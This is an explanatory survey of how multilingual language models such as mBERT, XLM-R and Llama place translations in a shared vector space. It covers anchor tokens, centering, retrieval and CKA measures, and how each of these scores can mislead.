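# Shared Cross-Lingual Geometry in Multilingual Language Models

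## Multilingual models and the claim of a shared space

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that learns from text in many languages. Like other modern language models, it turns words into vectors, which are lists of numbers that can be thought of as points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Researchers who compared these points across languages found that words and sentences that translate each other often lie close together, or occupy matching positions within their own language's part of the space. The literature calls this correspondence cross-lingual alignment. Here "alignment" refers only to vectors, but *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) notes that the word is also used for matching up words in machine translation and for making chatbots behave as people want.

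Much of the early evidence comes from multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google released in 2018. It is tiny by current standards, with 179 million parameters, but its design and training data are public, and the puzzle is easiest to see in this model.

### From text to hidden states

A tokenizer first cuts the text into subword tokens, using a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words usually get their own token, while a rare word such as "untranslatable" may be split into several. mBERT has one vocabulary of about 120,000 tokens for all its languages. Wu and Dredze (2019) note in *Beto, Bentz, Becas* that "DNA" is one of these tokens, so English and Chinese articles on genetics can give the network the same token. "Dog" and its German translation, "Hund", have nothing in common at this stage.

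Each token has an embedding, a vector that the model learns during training and uses wherever the token occurs. *BERT* (2018) introduced a design for English in which the input vector at each position is the sum of the token's embedding, an embedding for the position, and an embedding that marks which of two passages the token belongs to. In mBERT, this sum has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers. Within each layer, self-attention combines information across positions. The new vector at position i is computed from a weighted average of transformed vectors from all positions. The weight on position j is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where qᵢ and kⱼ are learned linear transforms of the vectors at the two positions and d is the length of those transforms. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

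A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that layer outputs for it. "Bank" has the same embedding next to "river" as next to "loan", but its hidden states differ because attention mixes in information from the neighbouring words. To get one vector for a sentence, researchers commonly average the hidden states of its tokens.

All these numbers come from training on prediction. mBERT is an encoder, so every position can use context from both sides. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, then replaces 80% of those with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The network predicts the original token at each chosen position from the final hidden state there. mBERT also learns to judge whether two passages were neighbours in the source text. A decoder, such as a GPT or Llama model, instead predicts the next token using only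 the tokens to its left, which makes it suitable for generating text. In both cases, training lowers the sum of −log p(correct token | context) over the positions to predict.

### Why the finding surprised people

Google trained mBERT on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, under-sampling the large Wikipedias and over-sampling the small ones (Hugging Face model card, *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*). In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) stress that mBERT had no marker identifying the language of the input and no mechanism pushing translations towards similar vectors.

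When training hides "Hund" in *Der Hund bellt*, the loss falls if the network gives "Hund" a higher probability between "Der" and "bellt". The same is true of "dog" in *The dog barks*. The total loss over all of Wikipedia is the sum of 104 parts, one for each language, and it has no term for the distance between "dog" and "Hund". A network with enough capacity could therefore keep English and German in unrelated regions without increasing its loss.

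In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) trained a deliberately oversized BERT on English Bible text and a clone language, which was the same text with different token IDs. When each language had its own position embeddings, the network scored .01 on a scale from 0 to 1 for matching words and sentences across the two languages. The same network with shared position embeddings scored .58 but predicted held-out text no better.

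mBERT did not turn out like that. Wu and Dredze gave it further training on sorting news stories into four topics, with English examples only, and then tested it on other languages. It reached 94.2% accuracy in English, 80.2% in German and 76.9% in Chinese, where guessing would give about 25%. Cross-lingual transfer of this kind is hard to explain if the network keeps every language in a region of its own. Pires and colleagues, for their part, matched translated sentences directly from the hidden states.

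Any translations that slipped into the training text are probably not the main cause of the alignment between languages. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained models with different proportions of translated sentences and found that alignment reached similar levels without them. The translations may have sped up sharing early in training, and they reduced the number of language-specific neurons.

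### Alignable, co-located, interchangeable

"Shared space" can mean things of very different strength, and a good deal of disagreement in this field comes from sliding between them.

Two sets of vectors are *alignable* if they have a similar shape, so that some simple map, such as a rotation, carries one onto the other. For example, a toy model with two-dimensional vectors might place "dog" at (2, 1), "cat" at (1, 2) and "car" at (−3, −3), and their German translations at the opposite points, with "Hund" at (−2, −1), "Katze" at (−1, −2) and "Auto" at (3, 3). The distance between any two English words equals the distance between their German translations, and rotating one set by 180 degrees makes it coincide with the other. Before the rotation, the German word nearest to "dog" is "Auto".

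*Double Trouble* (2026) has to remove an arbitrary rotation even between two independently trained English spaces before it can compare them. The rotation arises because training starts from random numbers and nothing fixes which direction represents what. Across languages, even the shapes of the spaces match only approximately. Hämmerl and colleagues list some reasons: concepts that do not translate exactly, differences in grammar, and training texts that differ in subject or size.

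Translation equivalents are *co-located* when their vectors lie near each other in one space, possibly after a fixed shift for each language. The definition allows a shift because a constant difference between languages can separate translations whose vectors otherwise match. Suppose each German word has the same first two coordinates as its English translation, and the third coordinate is 0 for English and 10 for German. "Dog" is at (2, 1, 0) and "Hund" is at (2, 1, 10). "Hund" is the nearest German word to "dog", at a distance of 10, but "cat" is only 1.4 away because all English words have the same third coordinate. Subtracting each language's average vector from its word vectors, an operation called centering, makes "dog" and "Hund" coincide. The third coordinate is a language-identity component, and the other two are language-neutral.

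Researchers score such cases by weak or strong alignment. In the definitions below, uᵢ is the vector of an English word, vᵢ is the vector of its German translation, and s is a similarity score, often the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Weak alignment, as Hämmerl and colleagues define it, requires s(uᵢ, vᵢ) > s(uᵢ, vⱼ) for every other German word j. Strong alignment also requires the English word to be more similar to its translation than to any other English word: s(uᵢ, vᵢ) > s(uᵢ, uⱼ). If s measures closeness, the toy model with three coordinates passes the weak test and fails the strong one. *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) warns of this situation, in which a weak-alignment score is high although the two languages lie far apart.

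A model trained on two languages can make them alignable without co-locating them. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) studies two languages that express the same hierarchy of hidden variables. It trains a linear probe (a simple readout) to recover one of those variables from the vectors of language A, then tests the probe on language B without refitting. When the model's training text contained no code-switching (passages that mix the two languages), the geometry of the two languages became similar, but more data alone never gave the probe substantial accuracy on language B.

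Two hidden states are *interchangeable* if the model can use one in place of the other. Suppose we copy the hidden state a model computes for "Hund" in a German sentence and paste it over the hidden state for "dog" in an English sentence. If the model continues as though the English sentence were about a dog, the two states are interchangeable at that point. Co-location does not guarantee interchangeability. For example, a later layer of the toy model might pass on the first two coordinates only when the third is close to 0. "Hund" would then have no effect in an English sentence, even though it coincides with "dog" after centering.

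In real models too, bringing the representations of different languages closer together doesn't always improve transfer, a problem that *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) examines for encoders. Part of the reason may be that a classifier on top of a model takes the whole vector as input and can give weight to some directions while ignoring others. Hämmerl and colleagues conjecture that transfer should succeed if some projection of the space makes task-relevant features outweigh those that mark the language, and if the classifier finds that projection. Strong alignment implies that such a projection exists but not that the classifier will find it, and the projection can also exist without strong alignment.

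### Three candidate explanations

The most ambitious explanation is that the model represents meaning independently of any language. English and German articles about dogs describe the same animals, so a network that encodes what a passage is about can use that information to predict words in either language. *LAReQA* (2020), a benchmark for finding answers across languages, raises the possibility that multilingual models "factor out" language. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the space as partially shared and "interlingua-like". An interlingua is a representation between the source and target languages that belongs to neither. Whether any geometry could amount to meaning is a further philosophical question.

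Pires and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, based on tokens that occur in text of every language, such as numbers and web addresses. Each of these tokens has a single embedding, which training adjusts using text from all the languages. The words around a shared token help to predict it, and it helps to predict them, so training pushes words from different languages that appear near the same token toward compatible vectors. Those words then affect their own neighbours in the same way, until the effect has spread through both vocabularies. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, call such strings anchor points and give "DNA" and "Paris" as examples.

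The anchor mechanism applies to shared tokens whether or not they mean the same thing in both languages. "Pie" means a pastry in English and a foot in Spanish, but the network receives the same token for both. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, found some evidence of this in small bilingual models of English and a distant language (Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili). When the two languages shared only the tokens whose meanings matched least, those tokens had more similar vectors across the languages than tokens whose meanings did match.

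Another possible explanation for the shared space is that the languages have similar structures. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, define the structure of a language as every property that does not depend on its script, including word order, word frequency and the way words take endings. If two languages pose similar prediction problems, one set of weights can solve much of both. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that the representations of different languages have similar shapes, and that a model can use less of its "capacity budget" by making the representations of texts with similar meanings overlap. Dufter and Schütze likewise suspect that a limited number of parameters forces models to save capacity in this way.

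Similar structure would make it possible to align the representations of two languages, but something else, such as the pressure to economise, is needed to put them in the same part of the space. Dufter and Schütze trained an oversized network on two languages with identical structure, and its representations of them were still separate when each language had its own position embeddings.

Structure also partly reflects meaning. "Dog" and "bark" occur together largely because dogs bark, and "Hund" and "bellen" occur together for the same reason. This overlap makes it hard to distinguish the structural explanation from the first one experimentally. The explanations predict the following results for the three main interventions available to researchers.

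| Explanation | Remove the shared tokens | Scramble the word order | Train a separate model on each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning that belongs to no language | Sharing survives | Sharing weakens as far as the text stops making sense | The spaces are alignable but not co-located |
| Anchor tokens | Sharing collapses | Sharing mostly survives, because anchors keep the same words around them | The spaces have no reason to be alignable |
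| Shared structure | Sharing survives | Sharing falls by as much as order contributes to structure | The spaces are alignable but not co-located |

Removing shared tokens and training models separately are both good tests of the anchor explanation, but neither can separate meaning from structure. Only scrambling sentences might do that, and only imprecisely, because a scrambled sentence is also harder to understand.

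Even the anchor question is less settled than it once looked. K and colleagues removed all word-piece overlap between English and Spanish and measured transfer on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy in Spanish fell only from 72.3% to 70.9%. But when Kallini and colleagues similarly removed overlap in small decoders, accuracy in Spanish fell from 74.59% to 42.67%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

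Each explanation may also be partly right. Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, found that the absence of shared subwords significantly affects transfer when the languages differ in word order, which suggests that shared subwords and similar structure may partly substitute for each other. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that strictly monolingual models align across languages better than shuffled controls. It concludes that the sharing inside multilingual models may come partly from joint training and partly from a similarity that monolingual models already have. On this view, linguistic structure or the world gives each language's space its shape, and something in joint training gives the spaces the same orientation.

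Anchors could play that role, and they are hard to remove completely. Dufter and Schütze point out that earlier experiments with separate vocabularies usually had both languages share the mask marker and other special tokens, which are very frequent and could themselves serve as anchors.

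## How near translations lie to each other

The simplest way to test whether translations lie close together is to take a sentence in one language, find the nearest sentence in another, and check whether it is the translation. Pires and colleagues ran such a test on mBERT in 2019, and many later measurements are variations on it.

### A nearest-neighbour test on mBERT

Pires and colleagues sampled 5,000 pairs of translated sentences from a machine-translation dataset and fed each sentence to mBERT on its own, without any further training. At each layer they averaged the hidden states of the sentence's tokens, leaving out the special markers at its start and end. This gave two vectors for pair i: eᵢ for the English sentence and gᵢ for the German one. They then computed the average step from English to German,

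m = (1/5000) Σᵢ (gᵢ − eᵢ),

added m to every English vector, and looked for the German vector closest to eᵢ + m in straight-line distance. The score for a layer is the share of English sentences for which that vector was gᵢ.

In a multilingual space, the step from a sentence to its translation should depend on the two languages but not on the sentence, so a single vector m should work for all 5,000 pairs. Pires and colleagues computed m from the same pairs they tested it on, but this did not reveal which sentences were paired. The average of the differences equals the average German vector minus the average English vector, however the sentences are paired. Adding m therefore has the same effect as centering both languages.

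The nearest German sentence was the correct translation more than 50% of the time in all but the bottom layers. A random guess would be right once in 5,000 tries. English–Russian and Urdu–Hindi showed a similar pattern across layers, so the result does not depend on a common alphabet. Pires and colleagues suspect that the bottom layers do worse because their hidden states still mostly reflect individual tokens, which differ between languages. Accuracy also fell in the last few layers, perhaps because the model needs language-specific information to predict a missing word.

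Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, ran a similar test with 3,000 candidate sentences and averaged the results over 30 language pairs. Without any shift, mBERT found the translation 77.6% of the time. The figure was 88.3% for XLM-R, a later encoder trained on far more text. Both did best at layer 8. Averages of older word vectors, aligned using bilingual dictionaries, reached only 11.3%.

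Libovický and colleagues also measured the distance between English sentences and their machine translations into German, then compared it with the number of edits a human translator would need to make. For centered mBERT vectors, the correlation was almost zero (0.005). Picking the right sentence out of 3,000 is much easier, and they note that spotting keywords might be enough for it. So these distances seem to capture roughly what a sentence is about, but much less of the detail that separates a good translation from a bad one.

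### Transfer between scripts and word orders

Pires and colleagues also measured cross-lingual transfer by training mBERT to label parts of speech in one language and testing it in another. Training on Urdu gave 91.1% accuracy on Hindi, although Urdu uses Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. This is strong evidence that mBERT can transfer between scripts, but weaker evidence that it can transfer between grammars, because Hindi and Urdu share most of their grammar and everyday vocabulary.

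Transfer accuracy was 49.4% from English to Japanese, compared with 87.1% from English to Bulgarian. Pires and colleagues suggest that word order may explain the gap, since English and Bulgarian put the verb before the object and Japanese puts it after. On average, models trained on a verb-before-object language scored 81.55% on other such languages and 66.52% on verb-final ones. However, models trained on a verb-final language averaged 64.22% on other verb-final languages and 63.98% on verb-before-object ones, so a shared word order does not guarantee good transfer.

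The anchor mechanism that Pires and colleagues proposed has to work indirectly for a pair like Urdu and Hindi, which share few word pieces because they use different scripts.

### Measures of position and measures of shape

Pires and colleagues used straight-line distance, but most later work uses the cosine, cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|). Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the vectors of sentence i in two languages, let n be the number of pairs, and let 1[...] equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Then

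retrieval accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[cos(uᵢ, vᵢ) > cos(uᵢ, vⱼ) for every j ≠ i].

This is the share of sentences that pass the weak-alignment test, so a model can score 100% without strong alignment.

Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, introduced a stricter version. With cᵢⱼ = cos(uᵢ, vⱼ),

MEXA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i].

A pair now counts only if each sentence is the other's nearest neighbour across the two languages. In a table of the cosines between n sentences and their n translations, the true pair's cosine must be the largest of the 2n − 1 entries in its row and column. A table of random numbers would therefore score 1/(2n − 1) on average, or about 0.5% with 100 sentence pairs.

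Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures something else. It never compares an English vector with a German one. After centering each language, it records the dot product of every pair of English sentences, Kᵢⱼ = uᵢ · uⱼ, and of every pair of German sentences, Lᵢⱼ = vᵢ · vⱼ. It then compares the two tables:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

The CKA score is 1 when the two languages' tables of dot products are proportional. Rotating all the vectors of one language doesn't change their dot products, so it doesn't change the score.

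If two sets of vectors have similar shapes, a Procrustes rotation can align them. This is the rotation or reflection W that minimises Σᵢ |uᵢW − vᵢ|², where the English vectors uᵢ are the rows of a matrix X and the vectors vᵢ of their German translations are the rows of Y. If XᵀY has the singular value decomposition PΣQᵀ, the solution is W = PQᵀ. Researchers need to fit W on some pairs and score it on others, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a rotation can map a few dozen unrelated vectors roughly onto a few dozen others of similar length.

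These measures can give very different results. For example, four sentences in language A could be represented as points in two dimensions, and their translations in language B as the same points rotated by 90 degrees.

| Sentence | Language A | Language B | Nearest B point to the A point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0), which is sentence 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 2), which is sentence 1 |
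| 3 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−1, 0), which is sentence 2 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −2), which is sentence 3 |

Every nearest neighbour is wrong, whether we use distance or cosine, so retrieval accuracy and MEXA are both 0. Centering doesn't help because the vectors in each language already average to (0, 0). Yet CKA is exactly 1, because the dot products between sentences are the same in both languages. For example, in each language sentence 1 has a dot product of 4 with itself and −4 with sentence 3, and sentence 2 has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1 with sentence 4.

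Fitting a Procrustes rotation gives the W that sends (x, y) to (−y, x). It moves (2, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), and each of the four translations then coincides with its counterpart. The two languages were alignable without being co-located, so a high CKA alone cannot show that a model puts translations in the same place.

### "BERT is Not an Interlingua"

In *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization* (2019), Singh, McCann and colleagues studied mBERT in the same year as Pires and colleagues and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 15,000 examples from XNLI in 28 languages, half of which they produced with Google Translate. They took the hidden state of the marker that opens every input, rather than averaging the tokens. mBERT's training uses this marker to judge whether two passages belong together.

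Singh and colleagues compared languages using PWCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis. It finds a pair of directions, one in each language's space, such that the sentences' positions along the two correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs in the same way and takes a weighted average of the correlations. By this measure, translations were most similar in the early layers and grew steadily less similar with depth until the last layer, where the similarity rose again. Grouping the languages by similarity gave a tree much like linguists' family tree, with the Germanic, Romance and Turkic languages on their own branches. Singh and colleagues concluded that mBERT partitions its space by language.

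The shift m, which Pires and colleagues added and Singh and colleagues did not, does not explain the disagreement. Constant shifts do not change correlations, so a fixed offset between languages could not have lowered the PWCCA scores.

Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, found the actual cause of the fall in similarity with depth by trying different combinations of sentence vector and similarity measure on the same data. Similarity fell only when they used the opening marker as the sentence vector and PWCCA as the measure. The fall disappeared when they averaged the token vectors instead, or kept the marker and switched to CKA.

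The marker is a poor choice because it enters the network with the same embedding in every sentence of every language. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) points out that its similarity across languages can only fall as it takes in information from the sentence. Del and Fishel found that in the first five layers, the marker's vectors had cosines close to 1 for both translations and random pairs. When they used those vectors to pick a translation out of 10,000 candidates, accuracy was almost zero. The high similarity that Singh and colleagues found in early layers therefore had little to do with the sentences' content.

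The title of their paper is still defensible, because in a strict interlingua a sentence and its translation would have the same vector, and Pires and colleagues describe mBERT's languages as separated in space. The family tree is also compatible with the retrieval results. French vectors can match Spanish ones more closely than Finnish ones while a French sentence's nearest neighbour in either language is still its translation. Del and Fishel compared 378 pairs of languages using averaged vectors and CKA, and they also found Slavic languages next to each other and Latvian next to Lithuanian. They concluded that most languages share a common space, though a few stood well apart from the rest, mainly Urdu, Hindi, Swahili and Thai.

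### How the scores can mislead

The marker's cosines are an extreme case of a common problem. The hidden states of many language models lie in a narrow cone, so any two of them point in nearly the same direction. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average makes them exact opposites. Kargaran and colleagues computed the average cosine between English and 116 other languages in Gemma 1 7B, once for translations and once for unrelated sentences. The two averages had a correlation of 0.92 across languages. A high average cosine between a language's sentences and their English translations may therefore mean only that its sentences have high cosines with English sentences in general.

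Retrieval avoids much of this because it compares the true translation with other candidates. But a crowded space can also contain "hubs", vectors that lie close to many others and so are often retrieved as wrong answers. One remedy is to divide each cosine by the average cosine between the two sentences and their nearest neighbours, which lowers the scores of hubs.

CKA has different weaknesses. Directions in which the vectors vary a lot dominate the score, and a direction with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much. Suppose the sentences in language B of the example are at (2, 0.71), (0, −0.71), (−2, 0.71) and (0, −0.71). Sentences 2 and 4 are now at the same point, so their vectors no longer distinguish them, but CKA is still 0.94 because the long axis is intact. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*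 (2024) also describes attacks that raise or lower CKA almost at will without changing how the network behaves.

CKA also rises when there are many dimensions and few sentences. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even unrelated vectors get a positive score, and that this chance level grows with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of sentences. For random vectors that vary equally in all directions, it is roughly d/(n + d). With mBERT's 768 dimensions, that is 0.88 for 100 sentences and 0.07 for 10,000. Real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the chance level depends on the effective number of dimensions rather than the nominal width.

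Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates similarity scores further. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. The highest of 1,024 chance scores will tend to exceed the highest of 144, so deeper models can look more alike just because they have more layers.

The standard safeguard is to shuffle the pairs, matching each English sentence with a random German one, and compute the score again. In the four-point example, the average CKA over all 24 possible pairings is 0.49, so a CKA of 0.5 would mean little there. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compares separately trained models and reports an average CKA of 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled pairs, so most of that score comes from the correspondence between sentences. Wu and colleagues used encoders with random weights as another lower bound.

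Gröger and colleagues use the shuffled scores to correct the original ones. They take a threshold τ that only a small share of shuffled scores exceed, and replace a score s with (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ. If the original score was a maximum over layers, each shuffled score must be one too. When they applied this correction to vision and language models, most of the increase in CKA with model size disappeared, but the overlap between the models' nearest neighbours still grew.

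Shi and colleagues reply that correcting a maximum over layers can remove a real trend. When they tested fixed layers with different preprocessing, the corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. Neither paper compares human languages, but a claim that larger models represent English and German more similarly would face the same difficulty.

Retrieval scores depend heavily on the number of candidates. If each wrong candidate has a 1-in-1,000 chance of lying nearer than the translation, independently of the others, accuracy with n candidates is 0.999ⁿ⁻¹, which is 91% for 100 candidates and below 1% for 5,000. Accuracy falls more slowly in practice because some sentences are easy to match however many candidates there are, but a score from a pool of 100 still can't be compared with one from a pool of 5,000. Scores also depend on which candidates are in the pool, since a sentence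 about volcanoes is easier to find among sentences about football than among other sentences about volcanoes.

### Measurements on decoder models

Most large language models are now decoders, and it is less clear how to get a sentence vector from them. The hidden state of the first token contains nothing about the tokens after it, yet a plain average weights it as heavily as that of the last token. Kargaran and colleagues therefore weight the token at position t by t/(1 + 2 + … + T), where T is the number of tokens in the sentence. Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, doubt that either an average or the last token reliably represents a whole sentence, partly because features of different tokens can cancel out in the average.

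With the weighted average and 100 sentences per language, Kargaran and colleagues measured how well 116 languages align with English. They took the best layer for each language and averaged the MEXA scores:

| Model | Average MEXA at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |

Llama 3.1 8B scores far higher than Llama 2 7B, which is nearly the same size, so size alone does not explain the improvement. The scores also depend on the text. On Bible verses in 101 languages, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.42, which Kargaran and colleagues attribute to old-fashioned spelling and looser translation.

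*Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of scoring alignment on three newer models, Qwen3-14B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B, using 997 sentences in 44 languages. The conclusions depended partly on how the sentence vectors were built. For example, the study measured how strongly a language's alignment with English correlates with its alignment with other languages in Qwen3-14B. Using cosine retrieval, the correlation was 0.95 with position-weighted averages and 0.55 with plain averages.

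No single method was best everywhere, but average neuron-wise correlation predicted performance most often. It takes one coordinate at a time and correlates its values across translations. Del and Fishel proposed it in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022), after finding that even CKA can fail as a measure of similarity between languages. Unlike CKA, average neuron-wise correlation changes under rotation, and it would give the four-point example a score of 0.

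von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, followed MEXA through the layers of small decoders that they had trained from scratch. Their English–German models have a billion parameters and 16 layers, and they differ only in the tokenizer. With a vocabulary spread over 419 languages, MEXA first reached 0.90 at layer 13. With a vocabulary for English and German alone, it got there at layer 10. In both cases the score dropped at the final layer, much as it had in mBERT. So the depth at which translations come together depends partly on how the text is cut into tokens, and a study that looks only at the last layer can miss most of the effect. The models with higher alignment in their early and middle layers did not gain any more from training on a second language.

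Languages can remain separate in a model even when retrieval scores are high. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) measured how far translated sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French lie from each language's average vector in Llama 3.2 1B. In some layers, the three languages form well-defined clusters, with sentences on average more than one standard deviation inside their own cluster. If a layer ignored language, each sentence would be equally far from all three averages.

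## What marks a vector's language

The fixed shift that Pires and colleagues used to match translations suggests a simple model, in which the hidden state is a sum:

h = m(language) + c(content) + remainder.

The first term depends only on the language and the second only on the content. Libovický and colleagues hypothesize that mBERT fits this model, and they estimate m by averaging the vectors of many sentences in the language. They reason that function words such as "the" and "of" are frequent in any English text and so weigh heavily in the English average, while content varies from sentence to sentence and should average out.

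Centering subtracts m and leaves the content c and the remainder. If the same words or sentences are available in several languages, averaging the centered vectors of each set of translations gives c, and subtracting c leaves the remainder. Any collection of vectors fits this formula because the remainder absorbs every error, so the model is informative only to the extent that the remainder is small.

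### When centering helps and when it misleads

Suppose a model represents four words by the vectors in the second column of this table. The third coordinate is 5 for the English words and −5 for the German words.

| Word | Original vector | Centered, balanced samples | Centered, samples on different topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 5) | (0.1, −0.3, 0) | (0.02, −0.06, 0) |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6, 5) | (−0.1, 0.3, 0) | (−0.18, 0.54, 0) |
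| Hund | (1, 0.1, −5) | (0.15, −0.3, 0) | (0.27, −0.54, 0) |
| Katze | (0.7, 0.7, −5) | (−0.15, 0.3, 0) | (−0.03, 0.06, 0) |
| Nearest to "dog" | cat, at 0.63 | Hund, at 0.05 | Katze, at 0.13 |

In the earlier toy model, the third coordinate keeps "Hund" from being the nearest neighbour of "dog". If each language's sample contains its two words equally often, the English average is (0.9, 0.3, 5) and the German average is (0.85, 0.4, −5). Subtracting each language's average from its word vectors sets the third coordinate to zero, and "Hund" becomes the nearest neighbour of "dog". The content term for this pair is (0.125, −0.3, 0), and each word has a remainder of size only 0.025.

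Suppose that the English sample comes from a magazine for dog owners, where "dog" makes up nine in ten of these words, and the German sample comes from a magazine for cat owners, where "Katze" makes up the same share. The averages become (0.98, 0.06, 5) and (0.73, 0.64, −5). Centering still removes the third coordinate, but it also removes topic, because the averages now contain topic as well as language. The English average lies close to "dog" and the German average close to "Katze", so subtracting them leaves both words' vectors near zero, and "Katze" becomes the nearest neighbour of "dog".

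Real samples differ in topic too, though less drastically. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, computed their averages from web text and think the differences they found between languages probably reflect topic in part. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) lists script, tokenization and domain as other things researchers can mistake for language identity. Using translations of the same text in every language removes differences in topic but not in script, since Greek and Russian translations still use different alphabets.

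### What centering does to sentence vectors

Libovický and colleagues estimated averages for 73 languages, each from about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, and repeated their retrieval test with centered vectors. They also fitted a linear map from each language into the English space, using 500 to 3,000 pairs of translated sentences that were not in the test.

| Sentence vectors | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
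| Unchanged | 77.6% | 88.3% |
| Centered | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| After a fitted linear map | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Centering removed over a quarter of mBERT's errors without using any translations, and the fitted map removed most of the rest. Unlike a shift, a linear map can rotate the space, stretch it and discard directions, so much of the difference that remained between translations after centering was linear but not a constant offset. The fitted map still captured only a rough correspondence. It raised the correlation between distance and translation quality from almost zero for centered mBERT vectors to just 0.163.

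Libovický and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's language from its vector. With mBERT, it was 96.0% accurate, compared with 91.8% for a dedicated language-identification tool trained on the same data. After centering, accuracy was still 85.3%. Results with XLM-R were similar. With older word vectors, which have one fixed vector per word, centering reduced accuracy from 99.5% to 2.3%, which is chance level for 44 languages.

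The 85.3% is surprisingly high. If every language has exactly the same average, logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, reaches its lowest training loss when all its weights are zero. It then ignores the vector and can only guess. The averages that Libovický and colleagues subtracted may not have exactly matched those of the vectors they classified. The first version of their paper, *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), reported a fall from 91.9% to 28.5%, so it is unclear how much language information centering leaves behind. They also point out that centering requires knowing the language in advance, and that subtracting a different vector for each language could itself help a classifier identify the language.

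Centering does not always help retrieval either. *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compared it with shifting one language's vectors by the difference between the two languages' average vectors. On the development set of BUCC 2018, a benchmark for finding translated sentences, mBERT scored 75.6% for German with unchanged vectors, 71.1% with centered vectors and 76.9% with shifted vectors. The order was the same for French, Russian and Chinese.

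The two methods are equivalent only when similarity is measured by straight-line distance. Liu and colleagues used the cosine, which depends on where the origin is. Centering moves the origin to the middle of the data and shortens the vectors, so an error of a given size in the estimated average can change their direction more. Whether centering helps therefore depends on how accurate the estimated averages are and on the measure of similarity.

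### Moving a token into another language

If the average really represents the language, swapping one average for another should change the language and leave the content alone. Liu and colleagues tested this inside mBERT. They fed it a sentence in one language and changed every token's hidden state at one layer to

h + α (m_target − m_source),

where α sets the strength of the shift. The remaining layers then processed the altered states, and the model predicted a token at each position.

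In one example, an English sentence about a girl across town who can help was shifted towards French at layer 10. With α = 1, the output began "girl qui can help me est all la way across town". The words for "that", "is" and "the" are French, while "girl", "help" and "town" are still English, as we would expect if function words dominate the average. With α = 2, more of the sentence became French, and with α = 3, much of it turned into commas and repeated fragments. A negative α always produced tokens of the source language.

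Many of the new tokens were correct translations of the words they replaced, even in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Urdu. The results were still worse than those of existing systems that learn to translate without translated text. Word order did not change because the method alters each position separately.

Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, measured the quality of such translations for single words. From a lexical database, they took English words and their translations into eleven languages, keeping only pairs in which both words are single tokens. They started from each English word's output embedding, the vector mBERT uses to score that token as a prediction, then subtracted the English average and added the target language's average. The nearest token was the correct translation 10.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% without the shift. The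 translation was among the ten nearest tokens 46.3% of the time, up from 24.4%. Applying the same shift to every word therefore often moves a word close to its translation, but the nearest token is usually a different word.

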